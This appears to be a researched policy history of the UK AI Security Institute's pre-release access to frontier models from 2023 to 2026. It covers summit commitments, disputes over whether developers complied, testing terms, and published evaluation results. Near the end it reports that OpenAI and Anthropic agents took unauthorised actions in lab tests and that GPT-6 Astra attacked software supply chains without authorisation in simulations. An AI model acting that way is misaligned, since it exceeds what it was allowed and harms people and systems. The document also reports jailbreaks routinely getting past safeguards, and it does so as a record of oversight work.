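On 2 November 2023, the second day of the AI Safety Summit, major AI developers met leaders from ten countries and the European Union. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK chair's summary of the meeting, lists the developers as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Everyone present "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, and acknowledged that these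 tests should take place both before and after release.

The statement has no signatories and does not oblige developers to hand over models. Unlike the June promise, it divides the work between governments. They accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models "developed within their countries", and planned to share the results with other countries where it was safe. On that reading, the US government would take the lead on OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Only Google DeepMind was in any obvious sense British. The statement preserved every government's right to protect its own citizens, but it gave Britain no special access.

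Sunak (2023) described something firmer in his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. He announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models "before they are released" and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. The chair's statement does not mention privileged access, and neither do the comments from Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Both men welcomed the new AI Safety Institute, and Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it.

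TIME's profile of Matt Clifford, who led the summit negotiations for Britain, reported that nine companies had agreed to share models with government institutes for testing before release. The statement lists ten names, or nine companies if Google and Google DeepMind count as one. British negotiators may well have received such assurances verbally, but the published statement does not include them.

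### The dispute over compliance in 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given the institute access to their models before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said in its newsletter's summary of the article that only Google DeepMind had given this access, and that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without a British test. Four people close to the matter told Politico that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let the institute try the new models they were about to release.

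Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and said Meta's main relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute. Others at the companies worried about leaks of trade secrets and release delays.

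The Center for AI Safety took the article as a strong sign that AI companies would not keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the voluntary arrangement itself prevented effective access to models, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

Some readers doubted Politico's facts. One commentator wrote online that people at the institute and at one of the developers had privately called the article very wrong, and that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early. Others doubted that there had been any commitment to break. In comments on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, one reader suspected that the supposed agreement was only the Bletchley session on testing, which had produced no specific commitments. Another thought the companies had probably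 given some verbal assurance and broken its spirit, but had not broken any concrete written promise.

Later evidence mostly supports Politico on the facts. In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, published that May, its chair, Hogarth, mentioned one frontier model that his team had tested before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch. TIME counted at least three such tests by January 2025, and the other two it named, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, came after the Politico article.

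A journalist could have missed a test, because the institute uses code names for the main AI companies and for each pre-release test. But Clark's remark implies that Anthropic had not yet started. The case against OpenAI and Meta was weaker in April, because they could still have provided access to the models they were about to release.

Whether anyone broke a promise depends on the company. Meta was not part of the June 2023 announcement and had joined only the Bletchley statement, which left the testing of American models mainly to the US government. Clegg's position was consistent with that statement, even if it was not what Sunak had announced. Anthropic and OpenAI had less excuse. According to TIME, Sunak got their heads, and Google DeepMind's, to agree at a meeting in May 2023 to give his government access before release. If so, releasing Claude 3 without a British test went against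 what Anthropic's chief executive had told the prime minister. It did not clearly breach the public wording, which let a company offer "priority" access instead.

None of the companies publicly denied having made a commitment. That suggests there had been some understanding, although a company might stay silent to avoid contradicting a prime minister while it was negotiating with his officials.

### The terms the institute accepted

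The companies never handed over the weights officials requested in 2023. TIME reported that the talks became strained in the weeks after the June announcement, until officials realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. The government dropped the request after officials decided that good relations with the companies mattered more, and officials privately conceded that they should never have made it.

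The models therefore stayed on the developers' computers. If a company's staff could watch the tests there, they might adjust the model so that it hid unsafe behaviour and passed. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests and would not require individual testers to identify themselves. They also agreed that the institute's staff would not type classified information into the models.

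This limited how they could study pathogens, but Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said a tester could ask for help with a harmless virus instead. He argued that if the model can design advanced experiments or give detailed advice for that virus, it can do the same for a dangerous one.

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI asked developers for a helpful-only version of the model alongside the one they planned to release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, a way to fine-tune the model, and regular discussions with the engineers who knew it best. Irving told TIME that, with the access the institute then had, some experiments were still possible only inside the companies, and he did not rule out asking for weights again.

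### Sixteen models in the first year

The institute published its first technical results in May 2024, from tests it had run in April. It did not name the models it tested but later said there were four. In some fields, the models could provide knowledge useful for both good and harmful purposes, while in others they struggled. Even basic jailbreaks got past their safeguards. The results showed that the government now had a working test team, but they are little evidence of what the promise of access delivered, because the models were already public.

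*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, reports that the institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. It names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the institute. Hersey (2024) noted in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that the institute had done this without any statutory powers.

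The total includes both models tested before release and models that were already public. If the three that TIME identified were the only ones tested before release, the other 13 or so were already public. But TIME's figure is a minimum, and the institute did not publish a breakdown.

Google released Gemini Ultra in February 2024, eight months after Sunak's announcement. Two of TIME's sources said that the institute's test had found no significant new risks. In June, Anthropic let the institute test a nearly final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An online analysis from that month, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that this access was shallow, because Anthropic had described its methods for getting around the model's refusals as internal and would probably have mentioned giving the British testers deeper access. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers of its models turn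 safety filters down or off.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The fullest public record of early access comes from two exercises the UK institute carried out with its American counterpart in late 2024. The first covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and the second covered o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and both gave the developer their initial findings before release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the first exercise. OpenAI acknowledged the second in its safety report on o1 but left out the results.

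Neither institute disclosed how many days the testers had. Their report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) mentions only "a limited period of access", and they used almost the same words for o1. In its planning estimates, the UK institute expected quick automated tests to take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. It expected tests with more manual work to take one to two weeks, and said full expert red-teaming could take several weeks. The Claude exercise included manual probing and attempts to break the safeguards, so by those estimates it probably took at least a week or two.

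In both cases the testers ran trial versions of their tasks, fixed the problems they found, and then ran the full set. They often set the model up as an agent that could use software tools over many steps to reach a goal. To measure hacking skill, for example, they hid a piece of text in a target computer system and had the model look for it.

The table shows the main scores. The figure in brackets is the score of the best model that the testers used for comparison.

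| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| UK: cyber tasks at "technical non-expert" level | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| UK: cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| US: improving machine learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

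In the cyber tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The machine learning row shows how far a model closed the gap between an unimproved program and the best human improvement. An "apprentice" is someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. The UK set had only 13 or 14 tasks at that level, so a single extra success would raise a score by about seven percentage points. (One summary line in the o1 report gives that model 46 percent, but the detailed results and the version published by the US standards agency, NIST, give 36.)

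Most of the differences are therefore small. The clearest new ability was in cryptography, where o1 solved three public challenges that no comparison model had solved. For Claude, the most worrying result concerned its safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that UK testers could "routinely" get round the safeguards in the version they tried, and that the US team had similar success with publicly available jailbreaks.

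The US institute gave Claude 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research in biology. Claude did significantly worse than human experts on three of the five sets, including those on cloning DNA and correcting laboratory procedures. It matched the experts at reading tables of data and, when it could use software tools, did slightly better than they did at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. On similar questions, o1 generally did about as well as the best earlier models.

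The US institute did not test what either model knew about biological weapons. The UK institute also tested biology but published none of its findings for either model. The public therefore could not learn whether Claude or o1 could help someone make a pathogen, though UK officials may have.

The institutes received an early version of o1, without all the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public product. The missing safeguards could have made the model's abilities easier to see, but this version also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the testers adapted their software to compensate. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a better-optimised version might score higher, and the UK team said it did not have time to judge the limit of o1's cyber abilities. OpenAI's outside testers had faced a similar problem with early versions of GPT-4 in 2022.

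The US team had help from government specialists whom a company could not easily recruit. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for the cyber tests, and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security for biology.

In both cases, the institutes warned readers not to treat their results as a judgement that a model was safe or ready for release. Neither exercise is known to have delayed a launch. TIME noted that, for security and intellectual property reasons, the UK institute often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings.

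### Deeper access to OpenAI's systems in 2025

The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That year, the institute got much closer to the access it had asked for when it tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises what the developers and the institute disclosed. OpenAI gave the UK testers helpful-only versions and let them read the written reasoning of the system that monitored for unsafe use. The testers looked for ways past the safeguards against biological misuse over repeated rounds.

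They found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. In response, OpenAI changed its product, its policy enforcement, and the training of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic gave British and American testers several versions of the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and changed their design after the tests.

These accounts come from organisations that wanted the collaboration to look successful, but the reported fixes are more concrete evidence of influence than anything the institutes published about Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1. Developers may also be more willing to give access for this kind of work because it gives them a list of faults they can repair, whereas a test showing that a model is dangerously capable could create pressure to delay its release.

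### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the minister's silence

Google DeepMind had cooperated earlier than the other developers, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without first giving it to the institute. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. They complained that Google had released the model without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*).

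The letter relied on a third set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that 16 companies made around the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies agreed to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing them. A company can meet the second requirement by disclosing that no government took part. The letter's signatories therefore had a good argument about the missing information, but the commitments did not require Google to let the institute test the model before release.

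A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with the institute and with outside specialists, including Apollo Research. The company then clarified that the institute had received it only after release. Google could perhaps have called this priority access under the June 2023 wording, but it was not the testing "before they are released" that Sunak had announced at Bletchley.

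By the end of the year Google DeepMind seems to have returned to its earlier practice. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that the company had given the institute early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). He said the institute aimed to publish results where it could.

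Secrecy about testing is harder to justify after a launch than before one, when disclosing a test would reveal an unannounced product. The question concerned models that were already public, and the minister could have answered yes or no for each company without disclosing the results. Without such answers, Parliament can learn that a developer has stopped cooperating only if the developer admits it or someone tells a journalist.

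### Mythos, before and after September 2026

According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings in April 2026, six days after the company announced the model. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

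Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the model it withheld from the institute, to a limited group of approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations got early access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models.

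Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly. TNW reported that UK officials suspected American developers were going along with a more protectionist US administration. The officials had some reason to think so, because in June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. The unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 may also have limited foreign access. But the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 in the second week of September, so American policy did not prevent all foreign testing of Anthropic's strongest models at that time.

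The institute had also become a more awkward partner. In August its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions during laboratory tests. There is no public evidence that this influenced Anthropic, and OpenAI, which had faced similar criticism, kept cooperating. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its release. On 28 September UK AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

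Critics disagreed about how much one missing model mattered. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" but noted that the British institute had more overall capacity than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more refusals and thought no serious British strategy could rely on the institute beyond the next two years. In early December it was still unclear whether Anthropic had given the institute Mythos 5.1 after its launch or resumed early access for later models, so the single refusal did not establish that Anthropic had a policy of withholding access.

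### The promised law

Ministers had considered making cooperation compulsory. In spring 2024, under Sunak, officials at the technology department began drafting legislation on the most serious AI dangers, according to GZERO Media's *The UK is plotting to regulate AI*. Sunak lost the general election that summer before any bill appeared. Labour, which won, had promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. In November, Ilott and Leung wrote that the new government planned to give the institute a statutory footing.

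That phrase could mean that Parliament would write the institute's existence and duties into law, or that it would require developers to provide models before release. The first would protect the institute from a minister who wanted to close it, but developers could still refuse access. Ilott and Leung expected the change to give the institute the "power and independence" it needed and to make clear to developers how they should work with it, but they did not specify a duty to hand anything over.

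By early 2025 the bill was "properly in the background", a Labour source told The Guardian. The institute still depended on developers to volunteer their models when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, more than two years after officials had started drafting the bill. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that such a body "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

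### The record by year

The table covers the models for which there is some public evidence about the institute's access. It is probably incomplete, because the government does not publish a full list.

| Year | Model | When the UK institute got access | Known depth of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None named | No pre-release test disclosed | Companies refused to hand over weights |
| 2024 | Gemini Ultra | Before release | Tests on Google's computers, without weights |
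| 2024 | Claude 3 | Not before release | None before release |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Before release | Nearly final version, probably shallow access |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October upgrade) | Before release, for a "limited period" | Tests of abilities and safeguards, without weights |
| 2024 | o1 | Before release, for a "limited period" | Early version without all its safeguards |
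| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | After release | Not disclosed |
| 2025 | GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | Before release | Helpful-only versions and the safety monitor's reasoning |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 | Before release, according to a parliamentary question | Not disclosed |
| 2026 | Mythos (April) | While Anthropic kept it from the public | Cyber tests, depth not disclosed |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Before release | Not disclosed |
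| 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Not before its limited release | None before release |
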